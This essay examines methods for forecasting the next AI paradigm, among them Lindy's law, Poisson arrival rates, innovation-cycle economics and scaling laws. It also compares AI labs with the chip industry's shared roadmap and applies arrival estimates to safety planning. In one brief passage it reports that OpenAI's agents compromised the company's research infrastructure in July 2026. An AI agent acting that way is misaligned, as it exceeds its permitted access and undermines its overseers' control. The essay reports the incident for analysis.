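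The formula is also only one version of Lindy's law. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien civilisations might last, assumes that the average remaining life is proportional to age. In Alexander's version, the distribution has such a long tail that the average remaining life is infinite. If the average remaining life of a nine-year-old paradigm is instead nine years, the chance of lasting another t years becomes (9/(9 + t))². The median wait falls from nine years to 3.7, and the chance of a successor within three years rises from 25 percent to 44 percent. Both versions fit the phrase "about as long again", depending on whether it refers to the median or the average.

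### When Lindy's law fails

The derivation assumes that the forecaster looks at a random moment, and even then a single forecast can be badly wrong. In 1970 the multilayer network was three years old, so Lindy's law would have given even odds of a successor by 1973. On Alexander's list, the successor came in 2010. In 2009, when the network was 42 years old, the law gave only a 2 percent chance of a successor within a year. A forecaster who applied the rule every year from 1967 to 2009 would have been about right on average, but that doesn't make any single forecast reliable. People also tend to ask about the next paradigm just after a breakthrough or an apparent slowdown, rather than at random moments as the derivation requires.

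Lindy's law, which says that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue, doesn't hold for everything. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) finds that the extinction risk of even-toed hoofed mammal species did not depend on how long they had existed. It tests this by graphing how many species survive to each age. A straight line means that the risk is constant if only the vertical axis is logarithmic, but that the risk falls with age, as Lindy's law requires, if both axes are. The test needs many completed lifetimes, and too few AI paradigms have ended for it to be useful.

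The law also assumes that the forecaster knows nothing except a method's age. A forecaster who sees that a method is about to run out of training text or electricity has good reason to expect a shorter life, but a method that has barely begun to scale may have far more life left than its age suggests.

Applying Lindy's law requires deciding what has to end. The forum post *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* lists the difficulty of defining "the thing" among the obvious objections to the law. In AI, a new paradigm often arrives without ending the old one. Reinforcement learning on reasoning did not replace pretraining, and LLMs could remain in use for decades after something equally important appears. Alexander uses the age of LLMs to estimate when the next comparable advance will come, which is different from estimating how long LLMs will last.

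He also gives a reason to doubt his own formula. In most fields, he writes, discoveries get harder but the number of researchers grows enough to compensate, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. If that is true of AI, a forecaster should use the average time between advances and give much less weight to the age of the latest one.

### Counting arrivals at a constant rate

The simplest model with a constant average gap is a Poisson process. It assumes that a new paradigm is equally likely to arrive in any year, however long ago the last one came. If the arrival rate is λ per year:

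chance of at least one arrival within t years = 1 − e^(−λt)

Alexander's list has three paradigms that arrived after 2010, in 2017, 2022 and 2024. Three in 16 years is a rate of 0.19 a year, and the formula gives a 43 percent chance of another within three years.

Three arrivals are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the true rate were only 0.039 a year, or one arrival every 26 years, there would be a 2.5 percent chance, approximately, of three or more in 16 years. If it were 0.55 a year, or one every 1.8 years, there would be about the same chance of three or fewer. These two rates are the ends of the 95 percent confidence interval, so the 43 percent chance could be anywhere from 11 to 81 percent.

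A forecaster can also average over the possible rates instead of picking one. If every order of magnitude of the rate starts out equally likely, then after n arrivals in T years:

chance of no arrival in the next t years = (T / (T + t))^n

With three arrivals in 16 years, the constant-rate model gives a 40 percent chance of another within three years and a median wait of 4.2 years. With one arrival in nine years, the chance of no new arrival within t years is 9/(9 + t), which is Alexander's formula. Lindy's law therefore follows from the constant-rate model when a forecaster knows of only one arrival and treats a long wait as evidence that the rate is low.

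Alexander's list is too short to show whether paradigms are arriving faster or the pattern is due to chance. The gaps shrink from seven years to five to two, but if three arrivals fell at random within 16 years, their average date would be at least this late about 14 percent of the time.

### What belongs on the list

Changing the list can move the estimate as far as the statistical uncertainty does. The table applies the same formula to four ways of counting since 2010:

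| What counts | Arrivals | Rate per year | Chance of another within three years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad list of important advances | 8 | 0.50 | 78% | 48–95% |
| Alexander's list | 3 | 0.19 | 43% | 11–81% |
| Pretraining and reasoning only | 2 | 0.13 | 31% | 4–74% |
| Only advances as large as LLMs | 1 | 0.06 | 17% | 0.5–65% |

The broad list adds five advances to Alexander's three:

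- AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012
- AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading Go player in 2016
- GPT-3, the 2020 model that could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt
- the corrected balance between text and model size in 2022
- prompts that ask a model to reason step by step, also from 2022

The third row uses Ge and colleagues' two technologies.

These rows are consistent because they give probabilities for different events. The chance of another advance as large as AlphaGo can be 78 percent while the chance of one as large as LLMs is 17 percent. A high rate that comes from counting small advances doesn't imply that the next advance will be a large one.

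Hindsight also shapes the list. Alexander chose landmarks "on the road to modern LLMs", so his list leaves out advances that didn't lead to them. It has no entries between 1967 and 2010, though a forecaster in 2005 would probably have included the LSTM, the Transformer's predecessor, which researchers introduced in 1997. A list made in 2026 may also lack a recent entry that lists made in 2040 will include, because the next major paradigm may already exist in an obscure paper.

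The estimate also depends on the starting date. Alexander's list has four arrivals in the 59 years since 1967, which lowers the chance of another within three years to 18 percent. Starting in 2010 is defensible because the field has grown enormously, but that is also when the fastest run of arrivals began.

Alexander dates the Transformer to its invention but training on human feedback to the chatbots that made it famous. Researchers had published a method for training neural networks on human preferences by 2017, so dating both by invention would put them in the same year. Counting OpenAI's 2026 pretraining gains as a new paradigm would make four arrivals since 2010 and give a 53 percent chance of another within three years.

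### Do major innovations arrive at a steady rate?

Economists have tested the constant-rate assumption on much longer lists. Many wanted to know whether major innovations cluster about 50 years apart and drive long waves of economic growth. People usually credit this idea to Joseph Schumpeter, although Silverberg (2003) doubts in *Long Waves* that he held it in that form.

In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) merged earlier lists of basic innovations into one series, counting each innovation once and using the earliest date when the lists disagreed. They then fitted a Poisson model whose rate could change over time and tested several precise definitions of "cluster".

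The rate changed over time. Earlier work with similar lists had found that it grew by 0.5 to 1 percent a year, but Silverberg and Verspagen found that a more complicated trend fitted better. Even after allowing for the trend, the counts varied more from year to year than a Poisson process would produce (overdispersion). But they found no regular cycle, and no sign that one burst of innovation set off another. They concluded that economists who attributed long waves to clusters of innovations had "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

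De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, reached a different conclusion from the same series, which runs from 1764 to 1976. Their model also has an upward trend of about 1 percent a year, raising the rate from roughly 0.3 innovations a year to 2.8. They report cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years on top of this trend.

There are good reasons to doubt the cycles. De Groot and Franses tried 66 possible lengths and kept the five that fitted best, and such a search will find some apparent cycles even in random data. By their own calculation, the 13-year and 34-year cycles are not statistically significant. The series covers only about three and a half repetitions of the 61-year cycle. The relationship they report between innovation and the economy is also inconsistent, since innovation was low during economic low points before 1850 and high during them after 1883.

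For AI, the more cautious result implies that a burst such as the one in 2022 and 2024 is weak evidence that another paradigm will follow soon. It also implies that the intervals in the table are too narrow if AI paradigms are overdispersed too. For example, if the variance of the counts is twice that of a Poisson process, three arrivals provide only about as much information about the rate as one and a half would under a Poisson process.

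The economic debate also bears on Alexander's closing prediction that AI companies will avoid risky new paradigms while LLMs keep improving with scale. If LLMs stop improving, he expects the companies to try the proposals they already have and, after a few months of confusion, to find one that works. On this view, paradigms arrive when developers need them, so a rate per year is the wrong way to forecast them.

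Gerhard Mensch proposed something very similar in the 1970s. He argued that companies neglect radical inventions while existing technology is profitable and develop them only when profits fall. As Silverberg recounts, Mensch found that innovations (the first practical uses of inventions) were more clustered in time than the inventions themselves, as his theory predicts. But other economists criticised his list as unrepresentative and his dates as somewhat arbitrary, and those who re-examined the question found much weaker evidence of clustering. Need alone is also not enough to produce a new technology, since processor clock speeds stalled despite the need for faster chips.

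These lists have their own faults. Their compilers mostly relied on expert opinion to decide which innovations were "basic", and weighted them all equally. They also recorded when an innovation was introduced, which can be long before it has any economic effect. Silverberg reports that in one study, a measure of innovation predicted productivity growth only 20 to 30 years later. Alexander expects a much shorter lag in AI. It took five years to get from the Transformer to ChatGPT, but he attributes most of that delay to building up computing power that companies now have.

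### The Step And Wait model

A Poisson process forecasts when something will arrive but not how much difference it will make. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) presents a model called Step And Wait (SAW) that forecasts both. It assumes that a technology's performance stays flat for a while, jumps, then stays flat again.

The study used records of technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory, printers and car batteries. For each technology, it tracked the best product on sale each year by one measure, such as the light a lamp gives per watt. Any improvement on the previous best, however small, counted as a step.

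The model has two parts. The "wait" part estimates how long the next step will take by combining a technology's own history with the histories of the others. Without the adjustments described below, the formula is:

expected wait = K × (c + total of past waits) / (K × n + d)

n is the number of steps so far, and K, c and d are constants estimated from all the technologies together. For a new technology with no steps, the formula gives Kc/d, the typical wait in other technologies. As steps accumulate, the constants matter less and the estimate approaches the technology's own average wait. The "step" part estimates the size of the jump in the same way. Both parts also adjust for the year the technology appeared, the number of competing technologies and a few other variables.

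To test SAW, Sood and colleagues hid the last five years of data for 25 technologies and forecast those years with SAW and competing methods. The table shows the median error in the logarithm of performance, so 0.13 means a typical miss of about 14 percent and 0.45 means about 57 percent.

| Model | Error without market variables | Error with market variables |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
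| No change at all | 0.24 | – |
| S-curve (logistic) | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| S-curve (Bass) | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| S-curve (Gompertz) | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential (Moore's law) | 0.45 | 0.30 |

SAW did best. More surprisingly, assuming no improvement for five years (second row) would have done better than using an exponential or any of the three S-curves. Many of the technologies barely changed during those years, while smooth curves always predict some improvement every year.

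SAW's advantage is less impressive on a second measure, which divides each error by the level of performance. SAW with the market variables had an error of 7 percent, the same as three of its rivals, and the no-change forecast did slightly better, at 6 percent. SAW is the best available model of irregular progress, but like the other methods it missed some of the biggest improvements. For LEDs, its forecasts were typically off by a factor of about four, and none of the other models with market variables came closer than a factor of three.

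The waits varied widely. Magnetic storage improved every 1.25 years on average and incandescent bulbs every 19.7 years. The median across the 25 technologies is 4.5 years, close to the 4.7-year average gap on Alexander's list since 2010. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because a step in SAW can be as small as a slightly sharper printer, while Alexander's landmarks changed the whole field.

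SAW is of limited use to AI forecasters because it describes improvement within one technology. Its closest equivalent in AI would be predicting the wait for the next record-setting model. Forecasting a new paradigm means forecasting the arrival of a new technology, such as the LED in a market of incandescent bulbs. SAW takes the technologies in each market as given and doesn't predict when the next one will appear. Sood and colleagues also left out research spending, which has changed enormously in AI, because they lacked the data.

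The method of combining a short record with longer ones from other technologies transfers to AI, provided that the records are comparable. Technologies in the same market tended to have similar steps and similar waits between them, so the estimate depends heavily on the comparison group, and it is unclear which group AI paradigms belong to. A method for predicting paradigms is worth using only if it beats the baseline forecast that no new paradigm will arrive in the next few years.

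One of SAW's findings may not apply to AI. When more technologies competed in a market, steps were smaller and waits longer, which the researchers attribute to competitors dividing a limited supply of money and people. In AI, the supply of money and researchers has been growing fast, so the many proposed alternatives to LLMs may not slow one another down.

### The Median Group's count of insights

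In 2018, the Median Group, a small research organisation, compiled a list of the insights behind modern AI, reaching back to Han dynasty China, and used it to forecast AGI. Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts, from about 2022, describes this model.

The model starts with an estimate of the fraction of the insights needed for AGI that people have already found. Users can enter their own guess or choose a Pareto distribution, whose long tail means that AGI may need vastly more insights than exist today. The model assumes that insights keep arriving at a constant rate. The Median Group estimated this rate by fitting a straight line to discoveries since 1945 that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM.

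Suppose researchers have found insights at a steady rate for A years, and the Pareto distribution has exponent k. The chance that AGI still lies more than t years ahead is then:

(A / (A + t))^k

With k equal to 1, this is Lindy's law again, applied to the age of AI research instead of the age of a paradigm. The two calculations are similar because both start from how much has happened so far and treat how much is left as almost completely unknown.

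In the version that Epoch AI reviewed, the Median Group's model gave a 4 percent chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 15 percent by 2100. Its median arrival date was after the year 3000. Alexander's method gives even odds of an advance as large as deep learning by 2042. The forecasts differ so much because Alexander assumes that one more large advance is enough, while the Median Group's model allows for the possibility that hundreds are missing. Better data on how often insights arrive would not settle the disagreement about how many are needed.

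Epoch AI's staff gave the model a weight of only 3 percent when they combined five such models. One weakness is that it assumes a straight line, when insights could come more slowly if researchers have already found the easy ones, or faster if more people are looking. The model also leaves out computing power by design. That omission is a bigger weakness now, because much of the progress since 2018 came from scaling up the Transformer, an insight already on the list.

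### Harder ideas and more researchers

Whether to expect arrivals to speed up or slow down depends on two quantities:

arrival rate = research effort × research productivity

Research productivity here means the number of discoveries per researcher. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated both quantities for Moore's law. To get an effective number of researchers, they divided the total research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers by the wage of skilled workers. This number grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts kept growing by about 35 percent a year, so each researcher in 2014 contributed one eighteenth as much to that growth rate as in 1971. On average, research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year, halving every ten years.

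Productivity fell on every measure tried, but the size of the fall depends on whose research is counted. It fell eightfold on the narrowest measure of the industry's spending, and 347-fold when only Intel is counted, because Intel was tiny in 1971.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether it is surprising that doubling chip density takes more researchers than it used to. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since 1970, so doubling their density again is a far larger achievement than the first doubling was, and it is not obvious that it should take the same number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues treat each doubling as the same amount of new ideas, and they acknowledge that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. AI forecasters must also choose what to count as one unit of progress. A paradigm that doubles the efficiency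 of a very large training run saves far more computing power than one that doubled the efficiency of a small run ten years ago, but a list of paradigms counts each as one arrival.

Inventing new technologies does not seem to have made up for ideas getting harder to find within old ones. Bloom and colleagues consider the possibility that each new technology resets the difficulty, as in the succession from steam to electricity to semiconductors. If this fully offset the decline within old technologies, a constant number of researchers could keep the whole economy growing at a constant rate. In the United States, however, effective research effort grew 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while productivity growth did not rise, so research productivity fell about 41-fold. This doesn't prove that new paradigms get rarer.

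Alexander expects growing effort to at least cancel out the growing difficulty. The two cancelled almost exactly under Moore's law, but chip companies had a target and hired as many researchers as they needed to meet it. Nobody has set a target for the number of new AI paradigms per decade, so there is no similar reason to expect their rate to stay constant.

The number of AI researchers has grown very fast, and AI systems now do part of the work. Alexander thinks the next large advance will therefore come sooner than Lindy's law suggests. METR's findings at Anthropic support him on the overall pace of research but are weaker evidence about new paradigms. AI assistance may be most useful for research with quick, measurable results, such as refining an existing method, and Alexander expects companies to avoid risky alternatives while LLMs keep improving. Effort on new paradigms could therefore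 grow much more slowly than total research effort.

Rapid growth in research effort may also use up the easier discoveries sooner. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in semiconductors fell so fast because research effort grew so fast. If so, a forecaster cannot assume that new paradigms will arrive in proportion to the number of researchers, human or artificial.

If AI assistance doubles the rate from Alexander's list, the chance of a new paradigm within three years rises from 43 to 68 percent. If ideas become harder to find and the rate halves, the chance falls to 25 percent. Both figures lie well inside the range of 11 to 81 percent that results from counting only three arrivals. More data will narrow that range slowly. If three more paradigms arrive in the next 16 years, it will still run from 19 to 71 percent.

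## What AI developers have in place of a shared roadmap

Counting past paradigms gives a very wide range of dates for the next one. Chip engineers rarely had to rely on such counts, because the people who built each part of the technology compared their requirements and wrote them down in a shared roadmap. AI developers have no such roadmap, but they have rough equivalents of most of what made it possible.

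| What the chip roadmap relied on | Closest equivalent in AI | Main weakness of the equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed physical measure, such as half-pitch | Scaling laws, pretraining loss and benchmarks | Companies measure loss differently, and benchmarks wear out |
| Theory that revealed limits early | Scaling laws and estimates of the remaining training text | Most known limits apply only to current methods |
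| Candidate solutions already working in laboratories | Published research | Small experiments may not show what works at large scale |
| Suppliers who needed years of notice | Orders for chips and data centres | The same hardware can run many training methods |
| A forum where rivals compared requirements | An industry forum and voluntary pledges | These cover safety practices and leave out research plans |

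### Scaling laws as a shared target

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how much a model will improve with more computing power. Developers fit it to models they have already trained. A common form is:

loss = E + A / C^a

C is computing power, E is the loss that no amount of computing power can remove, and A and a are constants that the developer measures. If a is 0.05, for example, cutting the removable part of the loss by 10 percent takes about 8.2 times as much computing power. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the 10 percent cut would take about a year and a half. They also estimate that "effective compute", which treats more efficient algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same cut would take 11 months.

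A developer could therefore write a schedule for loss much as the roadmappers wrote one for half-pitch. But if OpenAI had written one in 2025 from its own recent trend, the schedule would have failed within months, because OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in February 2026. A scaling law describes one method, and a better method changes the constants. Anyone who builds a schedule on a scaling law is assuming that no new paradigm will arrive, but the forecaster is trying to predict whether one will.

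Half-pitch was also useful because suppliers could work out their own tasks from it. A resist maker who knew the half-pitch planned for 2007 knew how fine a pattern the resist had to hold. From a target for loss, a data-centre builder could roughly estimate how much computing power to provide, but a safety team could learn very little about what the model could do. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

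Companies don't have a common scale for loss either. If two models predict the same code equally well, but one splits it into 10 percent fewer pieces, that model's loss per piece will be 11 percent higher. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would still need to test their models on the same text, which none of them had used for training.

Pachocki nevertheless proposed in November 2026 that developers use loss as a common measure. Each company would adopt shared limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. These limits would act as a ceiling, whereas chip makers treated their shared number as a pace to match or beat.

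Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that it leaves out reinforcement learning. As Lorica summarises Anthropic's concerns, a limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods. Leaving out reinforcement learning is a serious weakness, because a limit on loss alone would not have slowed the arrival of reasoning models such as o3.

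Benchmarks come closer to measuring what people care about, but they quickly stop being useful for tracking progress. Leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, according to the RAND research organisation's report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether AI systems can reproduce research results. The systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had reached the test's ceiling fifteen months later.

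Scores also depend on how much computing power the tester lets a model use. *More compute, more capability*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, finds that raising this limit changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the best models appear to be improving. Chip makers' node names eventually stopped matching the physical sizes of chip features, but anyone with a good enough microscope could still measure the wires.

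### Limits that theory can reveal

Chip engineers knew from physics, decades ahead, that leakage would become a problem. Theory also sets limits on AI, but Genewein and colleagues warn that these may be of little practical use. For instance, no computer will ever be able to search every possible game of chess, so none can play provably perfect chess, but programs play superbly without searching them all. A forecaster who knew only the theoretical limit could have predicted almost nothing about how good chess programs would become.

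The supply of training text is a more useful limit. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will exhaust high-quality text later this decade, but they describe several ways around the problem, such as simulations and text that models generate and then improve by searching for better answers. A shortage of text is one of seven possible bottlenecks they list, and they say it is hard to tell which would stop progress for years and which would only slow it. The roadmap's red cells were similarly ambiguous, but each had a number and a year.

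The constants A and a in a scaling law are more like lithography's k1 than like the wavelength of light, because better training data or a better network can change them.

### Candidates for the next paradigm

The roadmappers could list high-k insulators and FinFETs because researchers had already built them. AI researchers also publish many candidates. Genewein and colleagues sort them into "evolutions" of current methods and "paradigm shifts". Evolutions include letting models keep learning after release, and networks such as Mamba that process long texts with less computation. Possible shifts include hardware that imitates the brain's neurons, and replacing today's pretraining with a form of reinforcement learning.

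They consider it "near impossible" to predict true paradigm shifts or their effects. Nobody knows how much data, energy or computing power a new paradigm would need, so they call forecasts that extend past such a shift "quite vacuous". They also point out that a method's advantage may first appear at large scale, where testing it takes a lot of money and engineering. A small FinFET in a university laboratory showed that the design could control current, but a small neural network is weaker evidence of how a method will perform at large scale.

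Their pessimism is narrower than it first seems. They count reinforcement learning and long written reasoning as parts of the current paradigm, so the change that produced o1 would count as an evolution. They write that many researchers are working on such evolutions, and that developers will need some of them to reach human-level AI. One can therefore consistently think that someone could foresee the next change as large as reasoning, but that nobody could foresee the next one as large as deep learning.

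Alexander, by contrast, argues in Astral Codex Ten that companies would need only a few months to find a replacement paradigm among the proposals they have "lying around", and that progress would then continue from where it had stopped, at about the same rate. If he is right, a forecaster could extrapolate the current trend without knowing what the new paradigm was.

Both sides expect companies to turn to new paradigms mainly when the current one stops producing improvements, but they disagree about whether a replacement will be ready. Chip makers had X-ray and electron-beam lithography "lying around" for decades without switching to them, while immersion, which reused existing equipment, took over in four years. Alexander's figure of a few months is plausible for a method that runs on existing GPUs and is easy to test, but much less so for one that needs new kinds of chips. Since he doesn't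 name the proposals, readers can't tell which kind the companies have.

### Hardware orders

Companies have to order chips and build data centres years before they use them. In October 2025, OpenAI announced plans for $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure (*OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Such plans are the closest thing in AI to chip suppliers' long-range schedules, and they make computing power one of the easier things to forecast.

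But they contain little information about training methods. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. The amount used for other models rose by 17 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop.

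A data centre can switch to a different kind of work within days, while a lithography machine works at only one wavelength. AI developers therefore have less need to tell suppliers which method they will use next, and outsiders can't infer the method from hardware orders. A paradigm that needed special hardware would be an exception, because chip makers would need years of notice. The same flexibility makes it harder to limit one kind of training, since companies would probably move the computing power to another.

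### OpenAI's dated goals

AI companies sometimes set public dates. In the same October 2025 announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal." TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that when asked when AGI would arrive, Altman said he would rather pursue the 2028 goal and define what it meant than find a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone.

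| Goal | Date set in October 2025 | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had met the goal |
| Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open; OpenAI reports "strong progress" |

By "research intern", OpenAI means a system that does clearly specified pieces of research while people direct it. Some of these would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work in the research organisation. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they continued to set the research priorities.

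OpenAI probably met its goal, in the sense that its agents now do a lot of useful research work. But this is weak evidence that AI companies can forecast well, because OpenAI set the goal less than a year ahead, did the work itself, and judged the result. The March 2028 goal will be a better test because it is further away and more ambitious, though its value depends on whether OpenAI says in advance what would count as success.

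Neither of OpenAI's goals includes a training method; they describe only what the finished system should do. The ITRS tables gave each requirement a colour to show whether anyone knew how to meet it. OpenAI comes close to this in one case, writing that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

Safety problems can also disrupt a schedule. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

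### Why the companies don't plan together

Chip makers could share dates fairly safely, because nobody could learn how to make 65-nanometre lines from knowing when a rival would need them. In AI, the useful information is often the method, which a competitor with enough computing power may be able to copy quickly. For this reason, Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind METR's assessment of its research, and METR found it hard even to describe some of the omissions without revealing what it had agreed to keep secret. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI's loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he thinks the need for shared safety measures is more urgent.

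Competition law is another obstacle. American law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a court might treat a joint promise to delay better models as such an agreement. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which protected the chip consortia, requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research and reduces the damages that registered projects can face. Congress wrote it for companies doing research together, so it would probably offer less protection for an agreement to hold research back. Pachocki's proposal may be easier to defend because each company would adopt the limits individually.

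AI development cycles are also much shorter than those for chips. Cotra and Denain note that OpenAI's loss record covers 13 models in about four years, or roughly one every four months. If AI companies published a full roadmap every two years, as the ITRS did, about six models would appear between editions at that rate.

The companies do share some safety work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, publishes methods for testing whether models have dangerous abilities. It also describes the companies' safety frameworks, in which a developer specifies in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. One such ability is helping people with only basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons.

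In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary safety commitments. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the commitments include independent audits and protections against AI systems gaining unauthorized access, and that President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Altman has suggested that talks about limits on loss could build on the Accord, but its signatories have not produced anything like a shared research plan.

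### Would a public roadmap make AI safer?

People who build safeguards need advance notice, just as resist makers did. METR had to develop much longer tasks after its old ones became too easy for the best models, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes the same problem across the field. If evaluators knew a year or two ahead which abilities companies were aiming for, they could have tests ready in time. Governments could also prepare for particular abilities instead of guessing from the overall trend.

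Sarma and colleagues recommend that companies start by measuring, in a standard format, how much of their AI research is now done by AI systems. They see a collective action problem, because a company that publishes these figures alone may help its competitors or attract regulators. They suggest that the industry coordinate the sharing or that governments arrange it. OpenAI goes further, saying the law should require companies to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

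Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports how much research the company's AI systems do, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

The main argument against a public AI roadmap, based on the chip industry's record, is that it would leave less time to prepare safeguards. The chip industry wanted its roadmap to speed up progress and reduce duplicated research. Chip makers often tried to beat its dates, and no company could safely slow down while its rivals kept going. An AI company that saw a competitor's date for an automated researcher might respond by cutting its safety testing. A roadmap that listed promising methods could also save weaker companies years of failed experiments.

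Many people inside the companies want to control the pace of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 people who had signed a public statement by AI company employees by 28 July 2026, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Opponents don't want to slow down, and some worry about giving any group the power to set that pace. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, accepts that there are reasons for this worry but thinks that keeping AI under human control may require some kind of collective decision.

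A roadmap that listed required safeguards would reveal much less to competitors than one that listed future training methods, which would also be the hardest part to get right. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of capability, and a roadmap could use such levels in place of years. It would list the monitoring and security a company must have before developing AI at each level, and mark in red any requirement that nobody yet knows how to meet.

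Organising the roadmap this way would remove the published date that companies might race to beat, and it would direct research money towards missing safeguards. Companies would still have to disclose enough for outsiders to check which level they had reached. They would also need a measure that keeps working when the training paradigm changes, unlike loss, which stopped working when reasoning models arrived.

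## Using arrival estimates in safety timelines

A planner who knows which safeguards are required must still decide when to start building each one. Some take years, so the planner has to estimate when AI will reach a dangerous capability. The arrival rate of new paradigms can change that estimate a lot or hardly at all, depending on how far the planner thinks current methods will go.

### From an arrival rate to a probability

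Suppose a planner wants to know the chance that AI will reach some dangerous capability within H years. The calculation needs three more numbers:

- q, the chance that current methods will get there within H years
- r, the arrival rate of new paradigms
- L, the delay in years between a paradigm's invention and its full use

If current methods fall short and one new paradigm would be enough, researchers have to invent it within the first H − L years, or developers won't have time to put it to use. The chance is then:

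q + (1 − q) × (1 − e^(−r(H − L)))

If two new paradigms are needed, both must arrive in that period, and the last bracket becomes 1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x), where x is r(H − L).

The illustration below uses q = 0.3, H = 5 and L = 1, values that nobody has measured. Its rates are the middle and the two ends of the range consistent with three arrivals in 16 years.

| Arrival rate per year | Chance if one new paradigm is enough | Chance if AI needs two |
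|---|---|---|
| 0.039 | 40% | 31% |
| 0.19 | 67% | 42% |
| 0.55 | 92% | 75% |

To see which input matters most, start from the 67 percent case and change one input at a time:

| Input | Range | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate | 0.039 to 0.55 a year | 40–92% |
| Delay from invention to full use | 3 months to 5 years | 72–30% |
| New paradigms required | 1 to 3 | 67–33% |
| Chance that current methods are enough | 0.1 to 0.7 | 58–86% |

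The arrival rate matters most here, but only its range comes from data, and the other three ranges are guesses. Its importance depends on q. The three rates give 83, 91 and 98 percent for someone who puts q at 0.8, so better data on paradigms would hardly change that person's plan. The range widens to 14, 53 and 89 percent for someone who is sure that current methods will fail (q = 0).

A new paradigm may also arrive without supplying the missing ability. If only one in three would supply it, the middle rate falls to about 0.06 a year and the chance to 46 percent. Counting only advances as large as LLMs gives a similar rate. Applying both restrictions would probably count the same doubt twice.

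It is also easy to count the delay between invention and use twice. Alexander's list dates some paradigms by their first popular products, so it already includes part of that delay. Subtracting no further delay raises the middle case from 67 to 73 percent.

Finally, the formula uses the same arrival rate whether or not current methods work. If companies look seriously for alternatives only when progress stalls, as Alexander expects, new paradigms will arrive faster when they are needed. But current methods might also fail because the missing ability is unusually hard to produce, in which case the past rate would be too high.

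### How long a new AI paradigm takes to matter

If L were five years, as it was from the Transformer to ChatGPT, paradigms invented after today would add nothing to the chance in the example because they would come into use too late.

The next delay should be shorter, since companies have already done most of the scaling up. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that if someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain. But he also expects companies to avoid such bets while LLMs keep improving.

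Training for long written reasoning spread much faster than the Transformer did. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and three rivals released similar models within about five months. Google released an experimental one in December, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model and its training method in January 2025, and Anthropic released one in February.

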